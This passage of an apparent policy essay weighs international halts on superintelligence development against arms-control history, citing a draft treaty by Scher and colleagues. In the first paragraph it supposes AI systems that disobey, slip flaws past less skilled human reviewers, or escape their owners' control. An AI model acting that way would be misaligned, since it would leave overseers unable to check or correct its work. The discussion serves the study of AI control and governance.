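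A cap may still give some protection against a system that disobeys, because a system that cannot move money or install software without approval can do less harm. Some researchers are trying to get useful work from AI systems while assuming the systems might be hostile. This can succeed as long as the people giving approval understand what they are approving. It becomes harder when the system is better at the work than they are, since an engineer may not notice a flaw that a more skilled programmer has hidden. Arms control cases cannot settle whether such methods would work on the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, while Amodei's view that AI can be made safe suggests more confidence.

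The threat of retaliation may deter rival armies from letting their drones attack without human approval, as it sometimes deterred the use of gas. But if the danger is that a system escapes its owner's control, a country that responds to a rival's reckless project with one of its own makes a disaster more likely for everyone.

Governments' beliefs about the danger would then matter more than any threat. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens would gain nothing by cheating, so *g* in the repeated game would be zero or less, and a halt could last without perfect inspections. A government that expects to control such a system and use it to dominate its rivals would have a greater temptation to cheat than any weapon in the historical record has offered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in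 2025 to accept a halt.

A halt does not depend on the system's obedience, provided that it takes effect before anyone builds a dangerous system. But developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits computation because it is easy to measure, and they describe their thresholds as guesses. A limit could be too high to prevent a dangerous system, or so low that it blocks useful models without improving safety. The draft would also leave existing models running, so their owners would still have to decide what those models may do without approval.
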